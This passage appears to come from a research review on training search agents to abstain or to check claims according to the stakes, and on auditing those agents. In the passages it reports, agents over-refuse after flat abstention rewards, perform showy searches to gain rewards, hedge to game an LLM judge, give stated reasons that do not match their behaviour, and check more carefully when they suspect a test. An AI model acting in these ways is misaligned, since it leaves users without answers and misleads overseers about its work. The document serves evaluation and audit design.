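A developer can also discourage guessing by rewarding the agent for abstaining. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) first tried a fixed reward for abstaining, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When they trained the agent from scratch, even a reward of 0.05 for abstaining led it to refuse 99.9% of questions.

That seems out of proportion, since an agent should abstain for a reward of 0.05 only if it is less than 5% sure of its answer. Normalisation probably explains it. Early in training, many groups contain no right answer, and normalising the rewards in those groups makes 0.05 push the agent toward abstaining as strongly as 0.5 would. Abstaining is also much easier to learn than searching.

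Their method, AWA-RL, sets the amount separately for each question. If an earlier version of the agent answered the question correctly with frequency p, abstaining earns

1 − p^γ,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how bold the agent should be. A further adjustment lowers the reward when the agent abstains more than expected and raises it when the agent abstains less. With γ = 0.2, the setting that worked best, and before that adjustment, abstaining earns 0.13 on a question that the agent gets right half the time and 0.45 on one that it gets right 5% of the time. Abstaining is then the better choice on questions that the agent gets right less than about a quarter of the time.

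After a warm-up on demonstrations, the agent refused 19% of questions. The share of all questions it got right fell from 55.2% to 52.9%, but the share of its answers that were right rose from 55.9% to 66.2%. A fixed reward of 0.2 raised the share of answers that were right by a similar amount, but lowered the share of all questions it got right to 48.8%.

Yang and colleagues later tested a released AWA-RL agent on their questions whose evidence had been deleted, and it abstained on none of them. In about 60% of attempts, it was still requesting another search when it reached the limit of four. Raising the limit to eight increased abstention to only 0.5%, so the limit wasn't the main cause. Perhaps the agent had learned to recognize questions it tends to get wrong, but not to notice when evidence is missing. AWA-RL's reward depends on the question's difficulty, not on what the agent has retrieved.

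Training that rewards an agent for abstaining also needs to penalize it for abstaining needlessly. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that without this penalty, the model refused many more questions that it could have answered. Deducting a full point for a needless refusal worked better than deducting half a point.

### Searches for show

An agent rewarded for a visible sign of checking can learn to produce that sign without checking. In *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) rewarded an agent that answers questions about images for writing useful search queries. The agent searched on 98% of the questions in each of two sets, because it couldn't earn the reward without searching. A comparison agent searched on 80% of one set and 60% of the other.

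This happened even though the agent earned the reward only when its final answer was right. That condition stops an agent from being rewarded for good-looking searches that lead to a wrong answer, but it doesn't stop needless searches on questions the agent would have got right anyway. Sathish and colleagues therefore cut the reward to a tenth whenever the agent searched on a question the original model could answer without tools.

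The complete method also trains the agent to mark each retrieved result as useful or not, and compares its marks with those of GPT-5, which has access to the right answer. The resulting agent searched on 61% of questions in one set and 59% in the other. Its accuracy was 64% on both sets, up from 56% and 55%.

They also tried having a language model judge the final answers, because exact matching rejects "18 to 19 days" when the reference answer is "18–19 days". The agent began giving longer, hedged answers, some with several possibilities, and the judge sometimes accepted them, so they went back to exact matching.

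Developers of agents that write reports can't easily do the same, because a ten-page memo on infusion pumps has no reference text to match. They could instead extract particular claims from the memo, such as the flow rate, and score those against known answers, which would require the agent to commit to a figure.

Training on altered collections offers better protection against an agent that searches without using what it finds. If the developer has edited the primary passage or surrounded it with false copies, such an agent will often get the answer wrong. EchoSpec's bonus for retrieving the passage is harder to exploit than a bonus for searching, because the agent has to find one particular document. The agent could still retrieve the document and ignore it, but then it would usually lose the larger reward for a right answer.

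### Penalties that vary with the stakes

Each of these agents learned under a single penalty for errors, regardless of how its answers would be used. An agent that helps both students and nurses needs several penalties. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes more generally that a fixed penalty produces one balance between answering and abstaining, so if errors become more harmful, a developer generally has to retrain the model or switch to another.

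Stating the penalty in the prompt and varying it during training has given discouraging results so far. Mohamadi and colleagues trained models on logic, mathematics and medical questions with the same kind of reward as above, 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. A single model trained on many values of λ did worse than separate models each trained on one value. Moon cites another experiment in which a model was trained by reinforcement learning with the required confidence in its prompt, and its decisions were insensitive to that requirement. The trained version of Calibrate-Then-Act, which had probabilities in its prompt instead of penalties, gained only a little.

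These experiments concern whether to answer, except the last, which concerns whether to test a file's format first. A developer could combine methods from these experiments with EchoSpec's to train an agent whose checking depends on the stakes, but no experiment described here has tested this.

The developer would write several versions of each training task that differ only in what the answer is for, such as a quiz, a purchase or a prescription, and give each use its own λ. The developer would pair every use with every kind of question, so that the agent couldn't infer the stakes from the subject. The documents would come from altered collections, where another search can change the answer. Each search would carry the same small penalty regardless of the stakes.

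Suppose a search carries a penalty of 0.05 and always reveals whether the agent's answer is right. If the answer is wrong, the agent abstains.

| Chance that the answer is right | λ | Answer now | Abstain now | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.75 | Answer |
| 80% | 9 | −1.00 | 0 | 0.75 | Check |
| 99.9% | 9 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.95 | Answer |

The first two rows have the same evidence but different stakes, so the agent should treat them differently. In the third row the stakes are high, but the answer is so nearly certain that a check would be a waste. An agent rewarded for checking every high-stakes claim would never learn to skip that check.

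The developer would have to compare attempts only with others at the same stakes, and avoid dividing by the group's standard deviation. But without some scaling, the penalties of 9 would dominate training. Dividing all rewards and charges in a task by 1 + λ would solve this without changing the best choice, because 1 + λ is the same for every attempt at the task and, unlike the standard deviation, doesn't depend on how the attempts turned out.

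A severe penalty also works only if the agent is capable. The EchoSpec agent was right in 47% of the answers it gave to standard questions. With λ = 9 it would lose about 4.3 points per answer on average, so its best policy would be to abstain almost every time, and it would probably learn that before it learned to check. The developer should start with tasks on which the agent can be more than 90% sure after checking, and raise λ gradually.

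Given the results of Mohamadi and colleagues, it may be better to train a separate version of the agent for each level of stakes than to rely on one that reads the stakes from its prompt. With only three or four levels, this need not be very expensive. A program would choose the version based on the user's task, before the agent reads any pages.

A developer could also train the agent only to state its confidence accurately, and have a program decide whether that confidence is high enough for the stakes. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward that might suit this. For each of several tolerated error rates, the method finds the confidence threshold that lets through the most answers without exceeding that rate. A right answer earns a positive reward if its confidence is above the threshold and a negative one if it is below, and the reverse holds for a wrong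 answer. The program can then use the same confidence scores for a quiz and a prescription, with a different threshold for each. Che and colleagues' analysis also supports this approach, because an agent that always reports a confidence can't end up refusing everything. But Moon notes that at high penalties, the separately trained models of Mohamadi and colleagues did better than an outside threshold, so both are worth trying.

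## Auditing how an agent allocates its checks

A hospital that buys an agent can see the agent's memos and perhaps a log of its searches, but usually not how the developer trained it. An auditor can use these records, along with specially designed tests, to find out which claims the agent checks and whether its choices make sense.

Scoring the memos for accuracy isn't enough, because an agent can be right by luck. Suppose 1% of a certain kind of claim is false. A careless agent uses these claims unchecked, and a careful one runs a check that catches 80% of the false ones. After 100 such claims, the careless agent still has a 37% chance of having made no mistakes. If a mistake could kill a patient, the hospital can't wait for enough mistakes to tell the two agents apart.

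An agent's accuracy also may not reflect how it used its evidence. The version of Search-R1 that learned to write its reasoning in a fixed format was about as accurate as the original, but made proper use of retrieved text less than half as often. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (2026) examines each step of a run, even when the final answer is right. Most of the step-level errors it finds are what it calls document hallucinations, and errors are more frequent in longer runs.

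### What to measure

An auditor can score the agent's decision instead of its result. The score for each claim is the expected loss from what the agent did minus the expected loss from the best available option. In the earlier example with p = 0.1 and L = 100, the expected loss is 10 if the agent uses the claim unchecked and 3.45 if it checks. An agent that skips the check therefore scores 6.55, even if the claim turns out to be true. With L = 5, a needless check scores 1.05. The auditor needs to know p, which is easiest in a test where the auditor has planted false claims at a known rate.

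In ordinary work, the auditor can add up L for every false claim the agent used and G for every true claim it dropped. Suppose two agents each write a memo with 40 claims and get two wrong. Both get the founding year wrong, for a loss of 1. The first also gets the designer's name wrong, for another loss of 1, while the second gets the flow rate wrong, for a loss of 100. Both are 95% accurate, but their total losses are 2 and 101.

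The auditor should also measure the effort put into each claim, in searches or money, and compare high-stakes claims with low-stakes ones. If one search serves several claims, as when the agent opens the maker's manual and confirms five figures, the auditor can divide the effort among them. As with gates, the fair comparison is with an agent that puts the same total effort into randomly chosen claims.

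These measures can show that an agent checks important claims more, but not why. For example, it may check drug doses more because they tend to appear on longer pages. To find out whether the agent responds to the stakes, the auditor has to change the stakes and keep everything else the same.

### A paired test on the pump memo

The auditor could invent a pump, so that the model's training data contains nothing about it, and write a few documents about it. The distributor's data sheet always gives a maximum flow rate of 1,200 millilitres per hour. One more search will find the maker's manual, which confirms the figure in nine runs out of ten and gives 900 in the other. The agent then writes the memo under pairs of conditions that differ in one feature.

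| Feature | Low version | High version |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The memo is a writing exercise for new staff | The hospital will use the memo to choose a pump for emergencies |
| Novelty | The maker's previous pump delivered 1,150 | The maker's previous pump delivered 300 |
| Contestedness | A testing laboratory also reports 1,200 | The laboratory reports 900 |

The auditor should calculate the right response before running the test, because more checking isn't always better. Raising L from 5 to 100 makes a check worthwhile when p is 0.1. When p is 0.5 and the agent can run only one check, the same increase means it should drop the claim instead of checking it.

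The founding year is one control. Its stakes are equally low in every version, so the agent should check it about as often in each. Suppose an agent averages 0.4 checks on the flow rate in the exercise version and 1.6 in the purchase version. If checks on the founding year stay at 0.1, the agent has responded to the stakes of the flow rate. If they rise to 1.3, the agent has become more cautious about everything.

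A second control keeps the exercise the same but describes it in alarming words. Tafveez's models responded to descriptions of harm even when the penalty stayed the same, so an agent that checks more under this control may be reacting to the wording. To test the effect of contestedness, the auditor can replace the laboratory with a blogger who never measured the pump. The agent should check less in response to the blogger than to the laboratory.

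The agent also needs a real chance to find new evidence. When Pavlíček and colleagues compared search methods on tiny collections, nearly all the differences in verdicts occurred on claims where the model had received identical requests, so those differences couldn't show which method searched better. In the full collections, a single search missed complete evidence for 19 Wikipedia claims that had it, but further searches completed the evidence for at most three claims in each dataset. The auditor should therefore record whether the agent opened the manual, as well as how many searches it ran. The auditor should also remove the manual in some runs to test whether the agent stops and reports that it couldn't confirm the figure.

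Like *DRNOISE* and LaunderBench, this test compares matched cases, but it measures the agent's effort. If an agent checks the flow rate in 30% of exercises and 50% of purchases, the auditor needs about 90 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Spreading these runs over many products would be better than repeating one memo 90 times, since the agent may treat pumps differently from ladders. The auditor should also compare some runs of identical versions to see how much the effort varies by chance.

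### Checking a sample of claims

An auditor with less time can check a random sample of the claims in a finished memo and accept the memo if they are all right. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, worked out how much such a pass is worth. If f of a memo's n claims are false and the auditor checks b of them, the chance of missing every false claim is

C(n − f, b) / C(n, b),

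where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims from n.

Suppose a memo has 10 claims, two of them false, and the auditor checks five at random. There are 252 ways to choose the five, and 56 of them avoid both false claims, so the chance of missing both is 0.22. If a memo has 80 claims and two are false, the auditor has to check 40 to get a similar chance of missing both, 0.25.

The audit misses both errors only if both are among the claims the auditor leaves unchecked. When half the memo is unchecked, the chance of missing both is 5/10 × 4/9 for the short memo and 40/80 × 39/79 for the long one, or about a quarter in each case. The chance depends mainly on the share of the memo that the auditor checks, so checking only five of the long memo's 80 claims would miss both errors 88% of the time.

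An opinion poll doesn't have this problem, because it estimates a percentage, and 1,000 people are about as good a sample of a country as of a city. Five checks would likewise work nearly as well on the long memo as on the short one if errors grew in proportion to length. If a fifth of the claims in each memo were false, five checks would miss every error 22% of the time in the short memo and 32% in the long one. But one wrong flow rate can do as much harm in a long memo as in a short one, so a low percentage of errors may not be good enough.

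Bańka and Chudziak apply Bayes' rule to the formula to calculate the chance that a memo has no errors, given that it passed. If half of all memos have no errors and half have two, this chance is 1/(1 + q), where q is the chance that the checks miss both errors. Passing five checks raises the chance that a memo has no errors from 50% to 82% for a 10-claim memo, but only to 53% for an 80-claim memo.

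| Chance wanted that a passing memo has no errors | Checks needed, 10 claims | Checks needed, 80 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 40 |
| 90% | 7 | 53 |
| 91% | 7 | 55 |

The last row applies when accepting a bad memo loses 100 and accepting a good one gains 10. The auditor should then accept a memo only if the probability that it is good is at least 100/(100 + 10), or about 91%. This is the same threshold as in the earlier rule for using or dropping a single claim.

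A developer could exploit the formula by having the agent pad its memos with founding years and addresses. If the auditor checks five claims per memo, lengthening the memos from 10 claims to 80 raises the share that pass from 61% to 94%, although half of them still contain two errors. The auditor can prevent this by checking the highest-stakes claims first. If both errors are among ten high-stakes claims, checking those ten finds them, whereas checking ten of the 80 at random would miss both 76% of the time.

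The formula assumes a perfect checker. If the auditor catches only 80% of the false claims in the sample, the chance of missing both errors in the short memo rises from 22% to 34%. False alarms matter even more in a large sample. If the auditor wrongly flags 5% of true claims, a faultless memo has a 13% chance of passing 40 checks, so the auditor should confirm any error before rejecting a memo. Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on claims from two fact-checking datasets, and the results matched closely. But they used the datasets' own labels as the checker, so the test mainly confirms the arithmetic.

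The auditor should also sample the pages the agent read, because a sample of the finished memo can't reveal true claims that the agent left out, such as a recall notice.

### Audits of public systems

Most published audits examine citations. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems and reported results as of 27 August 2025. A program split each answer into statements and recorded which sources each statement cited. A language model then judged whether each listed source supported each statement, making about 80,000 judgments in total. The table gives the results for the five deep research systems.

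| System | Citations that support the statement | Relevant statements with no support in any listed source | Listed sources never cited | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 13% | 0% | 55% |
| YouChat | 72% | 75% | 66% | 63% |
| Copilot | 62% | 90% | 33% | 95% |
| Perplexity | 58% | 98% | 58% | 63% |
| Gemini | 50% | 54% | 15% | 80% |

Long lists of sources didn't make answers reliable. YouChat listed an average of 57 sources per answer but cited only a third of them. Some of the figures are hard to interpret, though. Perplexity's citations were accurate, yet 98% of its statements were unsupported, which is hard to reconcile unless most of the citations were on statements that the judge considered irrelevant to the question. Venkit and colleagues also give Gemini's citation accuracy as 40% in one place. The judge's verdicts correlated only moderately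 with human verdicts (0.62 on 100 test cases).

*DeepTRACE* measures whether statements match their sources, not whether the system chose the right claims to check. One of its scores could penalise good checking, because it treats sources as unnecessary if they fall outside the smallest set that covers every supported statement. If an agent confirmed the data sheet's flow rate with a testing laboratory, the laboratory could count as unnecessary and lower the agent's score.

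Newer audits fill some of the gaps. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a 2026 benchmark called DRACO, which has 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity in ten fields. The best system scored 65% on citation quality and 68% on factual accuracy. DRACO's heaviest penalties are in medicine and law. This roughly accounts for stakes, but it can't distinguish a drug dose from the year of a medical study.

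In systems where several agents pass information along, *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces each citation error to the agent that made it. In the two systems with stronger models, the main problem shifted from hallucinations by subordinate agents to citation errors by the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others. The system with a smaller model hallucinated at every stage. This kind of audit can show a developer where to add a check. But according to *Autonomous Research Agents*, an August 2026 survey, no benchmark yet checks the whole chain from a claim in the report, through its citation and the cited passage, to the reliability of the source.

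### Guarantees about error rates

Some methods come with a proof that the error rate will stay below a chosen limit. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) describes one for a stream of answers, where a reliable check is available but resource-intensive.

1. The program picks one of several cheap models, favouring those that have done well so far, and has it score the answer. It combines this score with how often other attempts at the same question agree.
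2. It accepts the answer if the score is above an upper threshold and rejects it if the score is below a lower one. If the score is in between, it pays for the reliable check.
3. It also sends a small random share of the accepted and rejected answers to the reliable check.
4. It uses the results to adjust the thresholds.

Suppose the user will tolerate accepting 20% of wrong answers. Each time the reliable check finds a wrong answer, the upper threshold rises by 0.8 of a step if the program had accepted that answer and falls by 0.2 of a step if it hadn't. These movements balance when the program accepts one wrong answer in five. If an answer had only a 10% chance of getting a reliable check, the check's result counts ten times, to represent similar answers that didn't get one.

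Hajihashemi and Shen prove that, with high probability, the share of wrong answers accepted will stay below the target plus a margin, even if the questions change over time. The margin can be very large at first but shrinks as wrong answers accumulate. With one cheap model, random checks on 10% of accepted and rejected answers, a step of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives a margin of about 34 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers and three points after about 100,000.

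The method did much better in experiments than the proof guarantees. On 400 trivia questions with a 20% target, it accepted 19.9% of wrong answers, compared with 40% and 33% for two versions that each used one cheap model. It also cost slightly less than either. But the "reliable check" on these questions was GPT-4o, so the experiment measured agreement with GPT-4o, even where GPT-4o was wrong.

The guarantee is also an average in which all errors count equally. A hospital could meet its 20% target even if every wrong answer it accepted was about a drug dose. It could run the method separately on high-stakes claims, but it would then take longer to collect enough wrong answers for a small margin.

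Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, tested a different kind of guarantee, conformal factuality, on agents that choose their own searches. After the agent writes its answer, a program scores each claim by how closely it matches the retrieved passages and removes the claims with low scores. The program sets the threshold using 30 questions whose claims are already labeled. It finds the highest score given to an unsupported claim for each question and, for a 95% target, uses the highest of these 30 scores as the threshold.

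If a new question comes from the same mix as the other 30, its highest-scoring unsupported claim is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 31. It will therefore rank first, and get past the threshold, about 3% of the time.

| Model and question set | Fully supported answers without the filter | Fully supported answers with it, among those with any claims left | Questions with any claims left |
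|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, HotpotQA | 81% | 95% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Natural Questions | 65% | 89% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Luna, TriviaQA | 85% | 96% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 71% | 93% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 65% | 91% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 67% | 95% | 60% |

The filter improved the answers that remained, but it left many questions unanswered. The guarantee counts an empty answer as a success because it contains no unsupported claims. GPT-6 Luna met the standard on about 98% of Natural Questions, but 83% of its answers were empty. A buyer who hears that a system is "95% reliable" should therefore ask how often it answers.

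The reasoning also fails if new questions differ from the calibration questions, or if the agent, its search tool or its documents change. A liar who publishes a false page after calibration changes the documents. Even without such changes, "supported" meant only that the model that wrote the answer judged that the retrieved passages backed the claim. Since the score rewards a close match with a passage, a false claim copied from one could easily score well. The experiment was also small, with 60 questions in each set and repeated divisions of the same 60 answers.

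### Logs and stated reasons

To see why an agent spent its effort as it did, an auditor needs a record of its work. *From Fluent to Verifiable* argues that a list of actions isn't enough, because it doesn't show which evidence supports which claim. A useful entry for the flow rate might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and source | 1,200 millilitres per hour, from the distributor's data sheet |
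| Use in the memo | Decides whether the pump is fast enough for emergencies |
| Estimates before checking | 10% chance of being false, high stakes |
| Checks | Opened the maker's manual, which gives the same figure for this version |
| Reason for stopping | Found the primary source |
| Decision | Use the claim and cite the manual |

The program that runs the agent should itself record the searches and pages. The agent has to supply only the estimates and reasons, which the auditor should treat as claims that may be wrong.

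Good records can save the auditor time. In *HANSEL* (2026), people who checked a web agent's answers with an interactive display of its evidence worked faster and found the task easier. They finished without leaving the display in 50% of trials, compared with 5% for an ordinary interface. These results cover only trials in which people reached the right verdict, so they don't show that the display helped anyone catch more errors. Someone who never leaves the display also can't find evidence that the agent missed.

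An agent's stated reasons may not be what caused its behavior. GPT-4o labelled nearly all the weak claims in LaunderBench correctly, then presented most of them as established when it answered from its own summary. The paired test can help here too. If the agent writes that it checked the flow rate because an error could harm patients, the auditor can rerun the task as a writing exercise. If the agent checks just as much but gives a different reason, it was probably not acting on the stakes in either run.

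Rewarding agents for good explanations could make this harder to detect. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) describes experiments in which a verifier scores agents' explanations. One experiment gives that score more weight in training and counts the claims in each explanation, since an agent could raise its score by claiming less. Another tests whether letting an agent consult the verifier before it commits to an explanation improves its reasoning or just leads it to pick the explanation that scores best. An auditor who uses a fixed scoring program should look for both problems.

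### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may check more carefully when it suspects that somebody is watching, and a capable model may notice that thirty tidy documents about an invented pump don't look much like the web. OpenAI's revised Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave, tells them to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like an evaluation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, which matters here because failing to open a manual has no obvious side effect.

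To test whether an agent checks more when it thinks it is being evaluated, the auditor can add a sentence to half the runs saying that the task is an evaluation. If the agent checks more in those runs, its ordinary test results probably overstate how much it checks in real use. If it checks the same amount, it may still have recognised the test in both versions.

Auditing real work is safer than relying on tests alone. The auditor can pick memos at random after the agent has delivered them and compare the checking effort recorded in their logs with the effort in the tests. An organisation could also plant a false page in the search results for a small share of real tasks, as long as a person corrects the memo before anyone relies on it. This gives the auditor a known error in an otherwise ordinary task.

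### Auditors with the same blind spots

Audits by language models are cheap, but the auditor may believe the same falsehoods as the agent. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 false claims. An auditor that catches 80% of them misses 20. If the auditor learned from the same data as the agent and also believes 60 of the claims, it may catch 80% of the other 40, but that is only 32 errors, and it misses 68. The agent then looks more accurate than it would with an independent auditor.

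Several of the experiments above could have this problem. Venkit and colleagues used GPT-5 as their default judge, and GPT-5's own deep research mode did best on most of their measures. The judge may have been biased, or GPT-5 may have been the best system, so a judge from another developer would make the result more convincing. Rehman and Yeh used the same model to search, write the answers and judge them.

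Auditing with a different model helps, although models from different companies are still trained on many of the same web pages. Planted errors are better because the auditor knows the right answer without asking a model. A program can also check sums, dates and units exactly. For other high-stakes claims, people should check a sample of the auditing model's verdicts, including some where it passed the claim.

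### What developers ask of their models

An audit also needs a standard to judge the agent against, which documents published by developers might supply. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (an earlier version, dated 27 October 2025) gives text from tools and web pages no authority to instruct the model. An auditor can test this by hiding a command in a page and seeing whether the agent obeys. But the rule doesn't cover false claims that contain no command, such as a wrong refund policy or flow rate. The same document lists incorrect medication dosages as an example of an error in carrying out a task, and its remedies include trying to avoid factual errors and expressing uncertainty.

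On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them. Minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Honesty includes being truthful about its uncertainty, and care includes doing work people can rely on. Mowshowitz adds that models must make their actions legible and support human oversight, which seems to favour keeping good logs.

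These values suggest that a model should check a claim more carefully when an error would do more harm. An auditor could use the paired test to find out whether it does. But the values don't specify how much checking is enough. One agent might open a drug's label before stating a dose while another reads a second pharmacy website, and both developers could say their agent had been careful. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. He contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue, qualities that would be even harder for an auditor to score.

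OpenAI measures how well its models follow its Model Spec with a set of tests presented in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). Some of the Spec's commitments concern the company instead of the model. For example, OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says the company intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue, which an auditor can't confirm from the responses alone.

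A hospital that wants an auditable standard will therefore have to write its own, with rules more specific than "Be careful with doses." A program can mostly use the log to check a rule such as "Before stating a dose, open the current label, record the page, and tell the reader if you couldn't find it." A person would still have to check a sample of doses to confirm that the agent opened the right label and copied the figure correctly.
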